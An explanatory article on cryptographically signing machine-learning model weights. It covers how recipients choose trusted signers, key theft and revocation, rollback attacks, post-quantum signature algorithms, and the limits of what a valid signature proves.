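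## How does a verifier know whose signature to expect?

Anyone can sign any model, so a successful check means little unless the recipient decided beforehand whose signature to accept. Suppose an attacker downloads my-model, alters the weights and signs the result with a free Google account. The new model.sig is a valid OMS signature with a genuine Fulcio certificate and Rekor entry, and the files match the manifest. The certificate names the attacker's account instead of ana@example.com, but the recipient's software can reject the signature on that basis only if the recipient has specified Ana as the expected signer.

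According to Apple's *TN3161*, a technical note on code signing, the system first confirms that nothing has changed since signing, then decides whether it trusts the public key "in this context". Apple can make the second decision for iPhone users because it issues the developers' certificates itself. No organization has that role for models, so each recipient has to choose a trust anchor. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that organizations list their accepted signers in a deployment policy and compare the signer with that list before checking any files.

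### What each signing method requires

The recipient needs something different for each of the main signing methods that OMS supports:

| Method | What the recipient must obtain | Usual source | What an impostor would have to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain key | The public key | The publisher, directly or through its website | The private key, or the source of the public key |
| Self-signed certificate | The certificate | The same | The private key, or the source of the certificate |
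| Company certificate chain | The company's root certificate | The company's website or IT department | A signing key, the company's certificate authority, or the source of the root |
| Sigstore | The signer's identity and login provider | The publisher's documentation | The signer's account or workflow, the login provider, or the documentation |

An impostor doesn't have to break the cryptography if the recipient gets the trust anchor from a place the impostor controls. For example, NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells users of the company's models to download its certificate from an NVIDIA web address, so they depend on that address being genuine.

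A self-signed certificate is little more secure than a plain key, because whoever creates it can write any name in it. The recipient's software should accept only that certificate. OCM, a separate tool for signing software components, does this by ignoring the list of certificate authorities that comes with the computer.

A company certificate chain is more convenient if several people sign or the company replaces its keys, because the recipient stores one root certificate and can then accept new signing certificates issued under it. But the commands in Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* accept trusted root certificates without an expected signer name. If the recipient supplied a commercial authority's root, the check could presumably accept a signing certificate that the authority had sold to somebody else. A root that the publisher uses only for models is safer.

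A Sigstore identity is easy to distribute because it is only a line of text. The recipient also needs Sigstore's root keys, which come with the software. According to Sigstore, five keyholders from different companies and universities look after the root of trust. For a private instance, securesign installs the company's root in a one-time setup step, but its example downloads the root file from the same address as the instance. Anyone who controlled that address during setup could supply a false root.

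The login provider matters as much as the identity. Two providers might both issue a token for ana@example.com, but one might have checked less carefully that the address was hers. Securesign's instructions list Google, GitHub and Microsoft as providers for people, and four platforms for automated workflows. Sigstore adds providers individually. Amihod (2025) announced in December that Fulcio had begun accepting tokens from CircleCI, a service that runs automated builds.

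### IBM's instructions for Granite

For example, IBM's instructions for verifying its Granite models tell users to run one command once they have the complete files. The command specifies the signature file, the expected identity (Granite.Preview@ibm.com), IBM's own login provider and two paths to ignore.

Using a company login provider helps because an attacker who signs with a Google account fails the check, however similar the account's name is to IBM's. To pass, the attacker would need to get into the IBM account or compromise IBM's login system, Fulcio or the recipient's computer. The command doesn't specify a private Sigstore instance, so the public one must accept IBM's provider, even though securesign's list leaves it out.

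The library skips .git and .gitattributes by default, so the options to ignore them are probably harmless and may be left over from an older version. The instructions show other signs of age. They describe the software as version 1.0.1, but the command installs version 1.1.1. They also spell the email address in lower case in the text but with capitals in the command. Software that compared the two spellings character by character would treat them as different addresses.

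IBM includes the README in the files it signs. The file history of *granite-4.0-tiny-base-preview* shows that IBM issued a new signature when it corrected the installation instructions and another when it removed a backup file. Someone who checked the new files against an old signature would therefore see a failure caused by ordinary maintenance.

IBM labels the feature "experimental" and warns that updates might break it. Soule and Bergmann's *IBM Granite 4.0* nevertheless markets cryptographic signing as one of the models' selling points, alongside an international certification. The two descriptions are compatible, since a signature can be genuine while the tools for checking it are still changing. But the warning matters to a company that wants to block every unsigned or altered model automatically, because a change in the tools could stop it from using genuine models.

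### When the expected identity comes from the wrong place

The library requires an identity for a Sigstore check, so users can't leave it out. But a user who doesn't know the right identity can still copy the one from the certificate in model.sig into the command, and the check will then succeed for any signer. A company that wrote its own verification program could make the same mistake by accepting every valid Sigstore certificate. Such a check would still detect a damaged download, or files that an attacker changed without signing them again.

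Copying the identity from the model's own repository is a less obvious mistake. IBM's *Granite-4.0-Tiny-Base-Preview* (2025), the model's page on Hugging Face, includes the full command with the email address and login provider. If an attacker took over IBM's account on the hub, the attack could go like this:

1. The attacker replaces the weights with a malicious version.
2. The attacker edits the README so that the command contains the attacker's email address and login provider.
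3. The attacker signs the whole directory, including the new README.
4. A user follows the instructions exactly, and the check succeeds.

Signing the README doesn't help, because the user relies on it before knowing whether the signature is IBM's. An attacker could do the same in a fake repository without breaking into any account. People ran a malicious script from the fake Privacy Filter repository, so the attacker could probably also have persuaded them to run a meaningless signature check.

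The Coalition for Secure AI says model signing "completely" eliminates the risk that a malicious or compromised hub could alter a model. This is true only if users get the signer's expected identity from somewhere other than the hub. IBM publishes the same instructions on its own website as on the hub, so a user who compares the two pages will notice a changed identity unless the attacker controls both.

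Even a careful user can have trouble keeping track of legitimate signers, because the right signer for "Granite" depends on which files the user wants and where they come from. IBM's *Granite Core Library* contains adapters, small sets of extra weights that give a Granite model new abilities. IBM signs these as Granite-sign@ibm.com, so a user who had saved the earlier address would reject them. Red Hat, which IBM owns, distributes a Granite model as a container and tells users to check it with Cosign and Red Hat's product signing key.

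### Protecting keys that publishers keep

Publishers who sign with a plain key or a certificate need to keep the private key somewhere safe. If they store it as an ordinary file on a server, an intruder can quickly copy it and use it anywhere.

A hardware security module (HSM) stores a private key and signs with it internally, so programs can request signatures but can't normally read the key. The model-signing library communicates with HSMs through PKCS#11, a standard interface, and the publisher supplies the key's location on the device instead of a key file. Securesign requires a key on one of three standard elliptic curves. The publisher exports the matching public key to a file for recipients, who check the signature as they would for any plain key. They can't tell from the signature whether the private key was stored in an HSM.

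A hardware security module (HSM) prevents a signing key from being copied, but not from being misused. Securesign lets publishers include the device's PIN in the key's location or read it from a file, which is convenient for automated signing. An intruder on the signing computer could find the PIN and use the device to sign malicious models. The intruder could no longer do this once the publisher cut off access, whereas a copied key would keep working until recipients stopped accepting it.

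A publisher can also rent key storage from a cloud company. The private key stays with the service, and the publisher decides which accounts can request a signature. According to Sigstore, Cosign and private copies of Fulcio and Rekor have built-in support for services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and HashiCorp, with plugins for others. The model-signing library has no such built-in support. Its signing options, listed in Sigstore's *model_signing.signing*, are a Sigstore login, a key file, a certificate or a PKCS#11 device. A publisher could still use a cloud service that provides a PKCS#11 interface, or sign the model in a container registry with Cosign.

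A training cluster is a poor place to keep a release key because it runs code from many people and uses many outside packages, any of which could be malicious. But the Coalition for Secure AI wants publishers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model between training and publication. A publisher can meet both aims by signing twice. The training job signs the finished model with its own identity, then a separate release system checks that signature and signs with the identity that recipients expect. If the release system skips that check, an attacker in the cluster can get a malicious release signed without access to the release key.

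Publishers can also require several people to approve a release. The package registry npm has moved partly in this direction. According to npm, a workflow that a publisher connects after September 3, 2026 can by default only stage a release, unless the publisher separately allows direct publishing. The TanStack attackers published malicious packages within minutes of hijacking a release workflow, and an approval step might have given someone a chance to stop them. Approval would help much less if the approvers couldn't independently confirm that the files were the right ones, which is a particular problem for weights.

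Recipients can't see any of these precautions. The library's check accepts a single key or identity, so it can't confirm that two people approved a model. A publisher could release signature files from two signers, but recipients would have to check each one and know that both were required.

### People, team accounts and workflows

If Ana signs with her personal work account, recipients have to expect ana@example.com. When she leaves, her old signatures remain valid, but her successor's will fail until recipients add the new identity. Her employer also has to close her account promptly, or she could keep signing models in its name. Improving, a consulting firm that sells this kind of work, prefers a company login provider because the system that removes departing staff then also controls who can sign. Membership of a GitHub organization is managed separately and can easily fall out of date.

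IBM's solution is a team account, which keeps the same name when employees come and go. But Sigstore's public log then doesn't show which employee signed, and someone who has left may still know the shared password. IBM's login system could keep a record of who used the account, but outsiders would not see it.

An automated workflow doesn't depend on any one employee's account, so staff turnover disrupts it least. Its identity on GitHub consists of the organization, repository, workflow file and branch. This lets recipients accept a company's release workflow while rejecting signatures from its test workflows. But renaming any of these changes the identity. PyPI explains that one workflow in a repository can't impersonate another, though this protection depends on the workflow's file name, which people with enough access to the repository can change.

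Names can also pass to new owners. If a company renames or deletes its GitHub organization, someone else may be able to register the old name and recreate the repository and workflow. GitHub (2026) addressed this by adding permanent identifiers to the subject field in its workflow tokens. The new format became automatic for repositories created after July 15, 2026, but owners of existing repositories had to opt in. The change may not protect people who check model signatures, because the expected identities in securesign's instructions still contain only names.

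For a company, a workflow that needs human approval before each release is probably the best choice. A team account is reasonable for publishers who upload by hand, and a personal account for someone who releases models alone.

### Linking hub names to signers

People usually know a model by its name on a hub, such as ibm-granite/granite-4.0-tiny-base-preview. To check the signature automatically, their software would need to look up "ibm-granite" and find the email address and login provider that IBM uses. No public directory appears to match hub names to these details for OMS signatures.

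Hugging Face has a similar system for uploads. *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (June 2026) announced that automated workflows could upload models without a stored password, as they already could on PyPI. A publisher enters the workflow's repository in the model's settings and can also specify the branch and workflow file. When the workflow runs, Hugging Face compares its token with these details and gives it permission to change that one model for an hour. Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* says the details must match exactly.

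This links a model's name to a workflow, but only to control uploads. Hugging Face doesn't sign the model, and the feature doesn't give recipients an identity to check. The hub could publish the link so that software could check for an OMS signature from the same workflow. However, anyone with permission to write to the model's repository can edit the list of workflows. An intruder with that permission could add another workflow and sign with it, unless the hub delayed such changes or alerted recipients to them.

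A prototype for Kaggle, Google's model hub, made the hub account itself the signing identity. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes how the hub signs each model during upload, using a Sigstore certificate for the uploader's account, and then displays the model as "signed". Access lists control who can sign for an organization. Publishers don't have to learn anything new, and recipients can derive the expected signer from the model's name.

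When a signature is tied to the uploader's hub account, it no longer provides a check independent of the hub. Someone who takes over the account can sign with it, and someone who controls the hub's login system can sign as any publisher. The signature still protects users against changes to the files in storage or on a mirror. Users would know which account had signed, but they would still need to know which account belonged to the publisher. OpenSSF's claim that they would no longer have to guess whether a model came from "Meta" or a fake account therefore holds only if they already know which account is Meta's.

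Publishers could instead list their signing identities on their own websites, as IBM does. This keeps the information off the hub, but users have to find the genuine website and copy the details by hand. A standard file at a fixed address on each publisher's site would let software fetch the details automatically. The hub would still have to link each account to the right website, and an attacker who controlled the website could change the file.

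The recipient's software could also save the signer's identity on the first download and refuse later versions from anyone else, which needs no cooperation from hubs or publishers. Remote-login programs commonly treat a new server's key this way. The first download has no protection, so a user who starts with a fake repository will keep accepting the impostor's signatures. A legitimate change of signer identity also triggers a warning, for example if IBM moved an existing model from its Granite.Preview address to Granite-sign. If this happens often, users will learn to ignore the warnings.

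With organization certificates, a certificate authority would check a company's legal identity, as already happens for Windows programs. This suits large companies better than the students and hobbyists who publish many of the models on hubs. Somebody would also still have to confirm that a given company owns a given account, because a legal name isn't a hub name and companies in different places can share a legal name.

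The most practical starting point is probably a list of signers that the hub publishes for each account and the publisher confirms on its own website. Software could save the list on first use and warn about later changes. An attacker would then have to compromise both the hub account and the website to deceive a new user, and existing users would still get a warning.

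## What happens when a key is stolen or an algorithm weakens?

People may download a model years after its publisher signed it. In that time a thief may copy the signing key, the publisher may discover a dangerous fault in an old release, or researchers may find a way to forge the signatures. The signature file doesn't change when any of this happens, so recipients need some other way to find out.

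### Following a stolen key

Suppose Ana's company signs with a plain key on a server instead of using Sigstore, and the following happens:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The company signs my-model 1.0 |
| June 10 | An intruder copies the private key |
| July 1 | The company, unaware of the theft, signs my-model 1.1 |
| July 20 | The intruder signs a malicious copy of version 1.0 |
| August 5 | The company discovers the theft |

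Suppose a company signs two model releases with a plain key, and an intruder steals the key and signs another. Someone who checks later will find all three signatures valid and cannot tell which one the intruder made. A plain-key signature, unlike one made through Sigstore, carries no trusted record of when it was made. The company therefore has to tell recipients to reject the key altogether, which also invalidates the signatures on its two genuine releases.

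If a timestamp authority had dated every signature, recipients could keep version 1.0. They would accept only signatures timestamped before the theft. The intruder can't get a March timestamp in July, so recipients would reject the malicious copy. They would also reject version 1.1, which is genuine but was signed after the theft, and the company would have to sign it again with a new key.

Finding *c* is difficult. If the company uses August 5, when it discovered the theft, the malicious copy passes. Notation, the Notary Project's tool for signing container images, does without *c*. It uses timestamps to keep signatures valid after a certificate expires, but ignores them once someone revokes the certificate, because the revocation date may not match the date of the theft. This is safe, but one revocation can invalidate years of legitimate releases. A publisher with good records could instead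 set *c* just after the last signature it made before any sign of an intrusion. In a case like Stuxnet, where the way the keys were stolen never became public, that might mean going back to the first release.

Re-signing old releases takes little work, since the publisher only replaces model.sig. But the publisher should sign from its own backup copies, or first compare the files on the hub with a manifest it saved before the theft. If it hashes whatever is on the hub, it could put its new signature on the intruder's files.

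### What the library does about expiry and revocation

A certificate has a fixed expiry date, but the certificate authority that issued it can revoke it earlier by announcing that nobody should trust it any more. Certificate authorities publish lists of revoked certificates or answer online queries about whether a certificate has been revoked. Many programs accept a certificate if they can't reach the authority, so an attacker who can block the connection can hide a revocation.

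The model-signing library handles the two differently for each signing method:

| Method | Expiry | Revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain key | The key has no end date | Recipients have to stop using the key themselves |
| Certificate | The certificate has an end date, but the signature has no trusted timestamp | The documented check has no input for a revocation list |
| Sigstore | The library compares the certificate's ten minutes with the recorded time of signing | Recipients have to refuse the identity or particular models |

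Commercial code-signing certificates issued since March 2026 can last at most 460 days, and many models stay in use for longer. Without a timestamp, software can either reject a genuine model after the certificate expires or ignore the expiry date, which would let a thief use an old key indefinitely. The commands Sigstore gives for checking certificates take a signature, the trusted root certificates and the model, but don't show what happens when the signing certificate has expired, so a company should test this before relying on them.

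With Sigstore, there is usually no key left to revoke, but signatures made with a stolen account remain valid. The owner can get the digests of the models the thief signed from the public log and publish them as a list of models to refuse. Recipients have to apply that list themselves, because the Sigstore check in OpenSSF's announcement of the format takes only the signature file, an identity and a login provider.

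Publishers can limit the damage from an unnoticed theft by rotating keys, which means replacing them on a schedule. Rotation is easiest with a company root certificate. With plain keys, each recipient has to get the new public key and keep the old one for earlier releases. The publisher could use the old key to sign an announcement of the new one, but a thief with the old key could sign a false announcement in the same way.

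### Serving an old release with a known defect

An attacker can also do harm without a key. Suppose the Python code in my-model 1.0 has a bug that lets outsiders run commands on a user's server, and version 1.1 fixes it. Someone who controls a mirror can keep offering 1.0 as the latest version. It passes verification because every file matches the manifest and the signature is the company's own. A timestamp doesn't help, because a copy of 1.0 from an honest mirror has the same date.

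Security engineers call this a rollback attack. Nesbitt cites 2016 research in which Santiago Torres-Arias, later one of Sigstore's creators, showed that a hostile server could point a Git branch at a vulnerable version of a program even if its developers had signed every commit. Hugging Face's repositories also use Git, so signed commits alone would not stop a rollback there.

The Update Framework (TUF) was designed for a registry that attackers have already broken into. It gives separate keys to four roles:

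| Role | What it signs | Where its keys are |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that each role may use | Offline, in hardware that people use about once a year |
| Targets | The names and digests of the available files | Offline |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current lists | Can be offline |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement that the snapshot is current | Online |

If a hub used TUF, the software downloading my-model would first fetch the timestamp file and check that it hadn't expired. That file identifies the current snapshot, and the software would refuse a snapshot with a lower version number than the last one it saw. The snapshot identifies the current targets file, which contains the digests for version 1.1. An attacker who controlled a mirror could offer the files for 1.0, but the software would reject them because their digests wouldn't match.

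The attacker might instead replay the entire set of old lists, which would all match one another. Users who had already seen the newer lists would reject them because their version numbers are lower. New users are protected by the expiry date on the timestamp file, which might be only a day away. It also defeats a "freeze" attack, in which a server keeps sending the same lists so that users never learn of an update.

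The timestamp key has to be online, so intruders are most likely to steal that one. They could use it to sign fresh timestamps and to show a new user an older snapshot until that snapshot expired, though Nesbitt says they could only sign timestamps. They couldn't add a malicious file without the targets key. To change which keys users trust, they would need a threshold of root keys, for example three out of five kept in different buildings. The same rule lets the registry replace a stolen key safely, because the announcement of the new key must be signed with root keys that the thief doesn't have.

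An offline targets key suits a registry with occasional releases better than a hub where thousands of people upload every day. TUF lets the targets role delegate to other roles, so each publisher could sign a list of its own models. But publishers would then have to manage long-lived keys again, or the hub would have to keep some of the delegated keys online.

OMS has no equivalent. The signed statement lists files and digests, with no expiry date or version number that has to increase, and one signer does the job that TUF divides among four roles. OpenSSF's June 2025 announcement mentions that the format might later include the model's version. That would help recipients confirm that they have version 1.0, but it wouldn't show them that 1.1 exists. Sigstore uses TUF to distribute its own root keys, but that doesn't ensure that a model is current.

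OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS* (2026) outlines plans for a second version of OMS that would combine several security claims about a model, but the outline doesn't mention rollback. Until OMS or the hubs add protection against rollback, a company can keep its own list of approved releases and remove those with known defects. Sigstore's log is of little use for this, because an entry shows that the publisher signed something later but not which model it was. Any automatic rule against old versions would need an exception for people who want one, such as researchers repeating an experiment.

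### The algorithms in use

Signatures also depend on a mathematical problem staying hard to solve. Sigstore's software used to rely mostly on the signature algorithm ECDSA with the standard elliptic curve P-256 and the hash function SHA-256. Trail of Bits has since removed the fixed choice of SHA-256 from Cosign and added an option to use another signature algorithm when signing individual files. The model-signing library's plain-key method uses ECDSA, according to a tutorial by the developer hsiangjenli. R. Sharif's proposal for signing model weights, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, specifies ECDSA with P-256.

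In ECDSA, the private key is a number *d* and the public key is a point

*Q* = *d* · *G*,

where *G* is a fixed point on the curve. Calculating *Q* from *d* is easy. Going the other way would take an ordinary computer about 2¹²⁸ steps on P-256, which is far out of reach. A large, reliable quantum computer could do it quickly with a method called Shor's algorithm, and its owner could then sign as anybody whose public key they had. RSA, another common signature algorithm, has the same weakness. Nobody has built such a machine. SHA-256 would hold up much better, so the digests in a manifest would still be reliable if the recipient had another way to confirm that the manifest was genuine.

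Post-quantum algorithms are designed to resist attacks by both conventional and quantum computers. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three standards for them, as Cloudflare's *NIST’s first post-quantum standards* (2024) reports. ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for signatures, and ML-KEM is for agreeing on encryption keys.

Sigstore (2025) planned to let people sign with post-quantum keys as soon as possible, and to convert its own services once reliable, vetted code exists in the Go programming language. Trail of Bits has since written Go versions of ML-DSA and of LMS, an older post-quantum signature scheme. Under this plan, publishers who manage their own keys could benefit first. A keyless signature would gain little from a post-quantum key while Fulcio still used ECDSA, because an attacker who could break Fulcio's key could issue certificates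 in anyone's name.

*Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (Conner, 2026), a talk by a Red Hat engineer, compares ways to convert Sigstore's services to post-quantum signatures. One adds a post-quantum signature to the statements that the log signs. Another puts two signatures in every certificate, so that older software can still read the conventional one. A third groups certificates in a Merkle tree and signs each batch once, which Conner considers the most efficient at large scale.

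### Why old weights need new evidence

Encrypted messages are already at risk from quantum computers, because an eavesdropper can store them now and decrypt them later. Signatures don't carry this risk, because a forger has to succeed while people still rely on the signature. If someone learns to forge ECDSA signatures in 2036, that won't deceive a person who checked and installed a model in 2026.

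Publishers have plenty of time to replace the signature on a short-lived file, but some files stay in use for years. People still download GPT-2, which dates from 2019. If its publisher had signed it with ECDSA and never replaced the signature, a forger in 2036 could work out the private key, alter the weights and produce a signature that looked as old as the original. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* describes the same danger for software updates, where an attacker could use a forged update to run malicious code on the machines that install it.

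One remedy is to sign the model again with a post-quantum algorithm before the current algorithm fails. This has to happen early, because someone who could break ECDSA might well keep it secret. The publisher must also still exist and be willing to re-sign a model that may be ten years old.

Timestamps can help with models that their publishers no longer maintain. If recipients can prove that a signature existed in 2026, it doesn't matter that someone could forge one in 2036. But a timestamp is itself a signature, usually made with an algorithm that would fail at the same time as the original signature's, so a forger could fake the timestamp too. Before those algorithms fail, someone has to get a post-quantum timestamp that covers both the old signature and its old timestamp.

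A transparency log makes this easier because its Merkle tree depends only on a hash function. One post-quantum signature on the root would protect millions of old entries. Even without that signature, a forger with the log operator's key couldn't make a false history agree with a root that independent witnesses had saved years earlier. Protecting the log's signatures, as in the first of Conner's approaches, therefore seems a good place to start.

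### Migration deadlines

An executive order in June 2026 directed US agencies to use post-quantum digital signatures on their most valuable and sensitive systems by December 31, 2031. The deadline for post-quantum encryption keys on those systems is a year earlier, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*. The White House budget office's accompanying memo calls for agencies to convert their remaining systems by 2035, taking into account risk and product availability, according to MeriTalk's summary. Britain's cybersecurity agency recommends finishing high-priority systems by 2031 and the rest by 2035.

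National security systems have a stricter timetable. New purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027, as The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* notes. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the National Security Agency wants signatures on firmware, the software built into devices, to switch first because they may be impossible to update after purchase. Model signatures are less urgent by that standard, since a publisher can replace model.sig at any time. The deadlines apply to government systems, not model publishers, but an agency that checks model signatures will eventually need post-quantum ones from publishers.

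### The lattice papers of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four theoretical papers about lattices, the mathematics behind ML-DSA and ML-KEM. An unreleased Claude model produced the findings. One paper describes a quantum algorithm that, on large enough instances, would beat every earlier attack on some of the problems these standards depend on.

A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. An ML-DSA public key consists, in simplified form, of a matrix *A* and a vector

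*t* = *A* · *s*₁ + *s*₂ (mod *q*),

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are secret vectors with small entries. Recovering them from *A* and *t* is a lattice problem. To keep keys short, ML-DSA builds the matrix out of blocks with a repeating internal pattern, which makes it a "structured" lattice. Cryptographers have long worried that this pattern might also help an attacker.

Earlier attacks take time that grows exponentially with the block size *n*, roughly as 2^(*cn*) for some constant *c*. The new algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows roughly as 2^((log *n*)^*c*) and is far smaller once *n* is large enough. At the sizes people actually use, however, it is much slower than the earlier attacks, which are already impractical.

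The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers who serve independently of their employers, assessed the result the same day, though several members had seen it two weeks earlier. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026), the group estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not come close to breaking ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of the standard. The larger versions use more blocks but keep *n* at 256, so they don't grow in the way that favors the new attack.

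The group expects someone to improve the attack soon, and said an improvement could change its view of the standards. The Block quotes Anthropic as calling ML-DSA and ML-KEM "two of the strongest public key algorithms available" while saying that the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The other three papers raised its confidence in lattices without the repeating pattern.

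AI-assisted attacks on signature schemes were already worth taking seriously. In July, Anthropic had published an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering. A researcher had developed the attack with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers later withdrew the scheme. HAWK was only a candidate, so the review process worked as it should, but anyone who had already signed models with it would have had to sign them again.

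The review group advised organizations to continue moving to post-quantum algorithms. Waiting would prolong reliance on ECDSA and RSA, which a far smaller quantum computer could break. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*, the group also recommended choosing the highest security level that each application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and designing systems so that any one scheme is quick to replace. The last recommendation seems the most useful for model signing. A software update could fix the Ed25519 flaw of the same week, but if an algorithm itself fails, publishers also need new keys and signatures.

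In the days before the papers came out, a rumor spread on social media that an AI lab had broken RSA-2048, a widely used form of RSA. Elon Musk said he had heard it from several people. The rumor did not prove true, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, and no lab had claimed such a result. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) confirms that Anthropic's research didn't concern RSA.

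### Lattices or hashes for signing weights?

SLH-DSA, NIST's other signature standard, doesn't use lattices, so the November attack doesn't affect it. It relies only on a hash function. The basic idea dates from the 1970s and works like this for a 256-bit digest:

1. The signer generates 256 pairs of random secret values, one pair for each bit of the digest.
2. The signer hashes all 512 values and publishes the results as the public key.
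3. To sign, the signer reveals one value from each pair, the first if that bit of the digest is 0 and the second if it is 1.
4. The recipient hashes the revealed values and compares them with the public key.

A forger who wanted to sign a different digest would need at least one secret value that the signer hadn't revealed, and would have to reverse the hash function to get it. Each key is safe for only one signature, because a second one would reveal more of the secrets. Practical schemes therefore combine a great many one-time keys in a Merkle tree. With LMS, the signer has to keep track of which keys it has used, and restoring an old backup could cause a disastrous repeat. SLH-DSA removes this burden but has larger signatures:

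| Algorithm | Public key | Signature | A large quantum computer could break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | Yes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | No practical attack known |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | No practical attack known |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | No practical attack known |
| SLH-DSA-256f | 64 bytes | 49,856 bytes | No practical attack known |

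Signature size matters a great deal for websites because a browser may need several signatures each time it connects. Before the November papers, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, argued in *Support for modern cryptographic algorithms in Workers* that people should use ML-DSA for now while NIST considers nine newer candidates.

Signature size hardly matters for model weights. The largest signature in the table is about 50 KB, while a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB. Signing with SLH-DSA is also slow, but a publisher signs each release only once, and hashing the files takes much longer.

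A hash-based signature such as SLH-DSA also adds little new risk, because every OMS signature already depends on a hash function to detect changes to the files. If attackers could reverse SHA-256 at will, they could probably also replace the weights without changing their digests, and no signature algorithm would help. ML-DSA adds a second assumption, that structured lattice problems will stay hard for as long as people use the model. SLH-DSA is therefore the more cautious choice for weights, if publishers' hardware and recipients' software support it.

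The envelope in an OMS file has room for several signatures, so a publisher could sign with both ECDSA, for existing software, and SLH-DSA, for the long term. Recipients would get the full benefit only if their software required both signatures. If it accepted either one, an attacker who could break ECDSA could delete the SLH-DSA signature and forge the ECDSA one.

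## What does a valid signature prove, and what does it leave open?

Even if nobody has stolen the key and the algorithm is sound, a successful check shows only that the holder of a certain key or identity signed a list of digests and that the recipient's files match that list. It takes other evidence to show that the signer made the model or that the model is safe.

### What the check establishes

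Suppose a recipient checks my-model and expects Ana's signature. For the signed statement *p*, Ana's public key *pk*, the signature *s* and the listed digests *dᵢ*, the library confirms that

Verify(*pk*, *H*(*p*), *s*) succeeds, and *H*(*fileᵢ*) = *dᵢ* for every listed file.

A valid signature means somebody with access to Ana's private key signed the list. Matching digests mean the recipient has the files on that list. The library never runs the model and has no information about how it was made.

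To get from there to "Ana released the files I am running", the recipient has to make several assumptions:

| Assumption | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| Only Ana can sign with this key or account | A thief's signature passes |
| The key or account really belongs to Ana | The recipient accepts an impostor |
| Nobody can forge signatures or make a different file with the same digest | An attacker can alter the model without causing an error |
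| The recipient's computer and software work correctly | The software may accept any model |
| The loader uses the files that the library checked, and no others | The recipient runs something that nobody checked |

The last assumption can fail if somebody changes a file after the check, or if the loader also fetches code from elsewhere. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends checking a model after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory.

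A valid signature doesn't prove that a model is the one its producer "intended to release", though the same paper says recipients can be assured of this. Signing software signs whatever is in the directory, including a file that an intruder put there an hour earlier. In 2020, SolarWinds signed and released an update without knowing that attackers had inserted malicious code into it.

### Six stronger conclusions

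None of the following conclusions follows from a valid signature alone:

| Conclusion | Why a signature doesn't establish it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The signer trained the model | Anyone can sign a copy of someone else's model | Comparing the weights with those of other models |
| The training data was clean | The signature covers only the finished files | A signed list of datasets, and an inspection of them |
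| The weights contain no backdoor | Someone may have planted one before signing | Backdoor scans, and limits on what the model can do |
| The files are safe to load | A signed file can contain harmful code | File formats that can't hold code, and an isolated computer |
| This is the latest version | Old releases keep their valid signatures | A signed, dated list of current releases |
| The model behaves as its card says | The signer may be wrong or lying | Independent tests of the same files |

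To sign a model, a company needs only a copy of it. It could download a rival's model, put its own name in the README and sign the result. If the rival had also signed the model, both signatures would be valid. A public log might show who signed first, but the first signer isn't necessarily the company that trained the model, especially if the real developer never signed it.

According to the Coalition for Secure AI, signing lets producers assert ownership of their models. If a company signs everything it releases and recipients check the signatures, nobody else can pass off a model as that company's work. But signing doesn't stop someone from presenting the company's model as their own. If they change even a single weight, the file's digest changes, and a search for matching digests would miss the copy.

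Cisco's Model Provenance Kit checks whether two models share an origin by comparing the models themselves. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) explains that a model card may claim its developer trained the model from scratch when it is really a modified copy. The tool compares the models' architectures first, then their weights if the architectures don't settle the question. One test compares embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents words and parts of words. The geometric relationships between embeddings are particular to one training run and survive fine-tuning, so they can reveal a shared origin even if every file has a different digest.

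The architecture comparison is weaker evidence. The tool treats two models as related if their architecture specifications are identical, but the same article points out that a configuration file can't show whether anyone copied the weights. A match also doesn't show which model came first.

Building on another developer's model is common and often legitimate. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its Composer 2 model partly on Kimi 2.5, a model from a Chinese startup. If Cursor signed Composer 2's files, the signature would correctly identify Cursor, but a recipient could not tell from it that the model was partly built on Kimi.

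Recipients usually know even less about the training data. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* quotes researchers at F5 Labs, a security group, who studied Chinese open-weight models. They say that developers mostly don't disclose their training data and that users have no guarantee that nobody interfered with the training. If somebody later found that a dataset was poisoned, recipients could use a signed list of datasets to look up which models had used it. The list could still be incomplete, and a dataset on it could contain harmful examples that nobody has found yet.

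Whether files are safe to load depends partly on their format. Publishers have often distributed weights as Pickle files, which can run any code they contain when a program opens them. A signature on a Pickle file shows who vouched for that code, but the code may still be malicious. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that an organization can ban the format in its deployment policy, regardless of who signed the file. The safetensors format avoids the problem because it stores only numbers and descriptions of them. Some models also come with Python files, which need the same caution as any other program.

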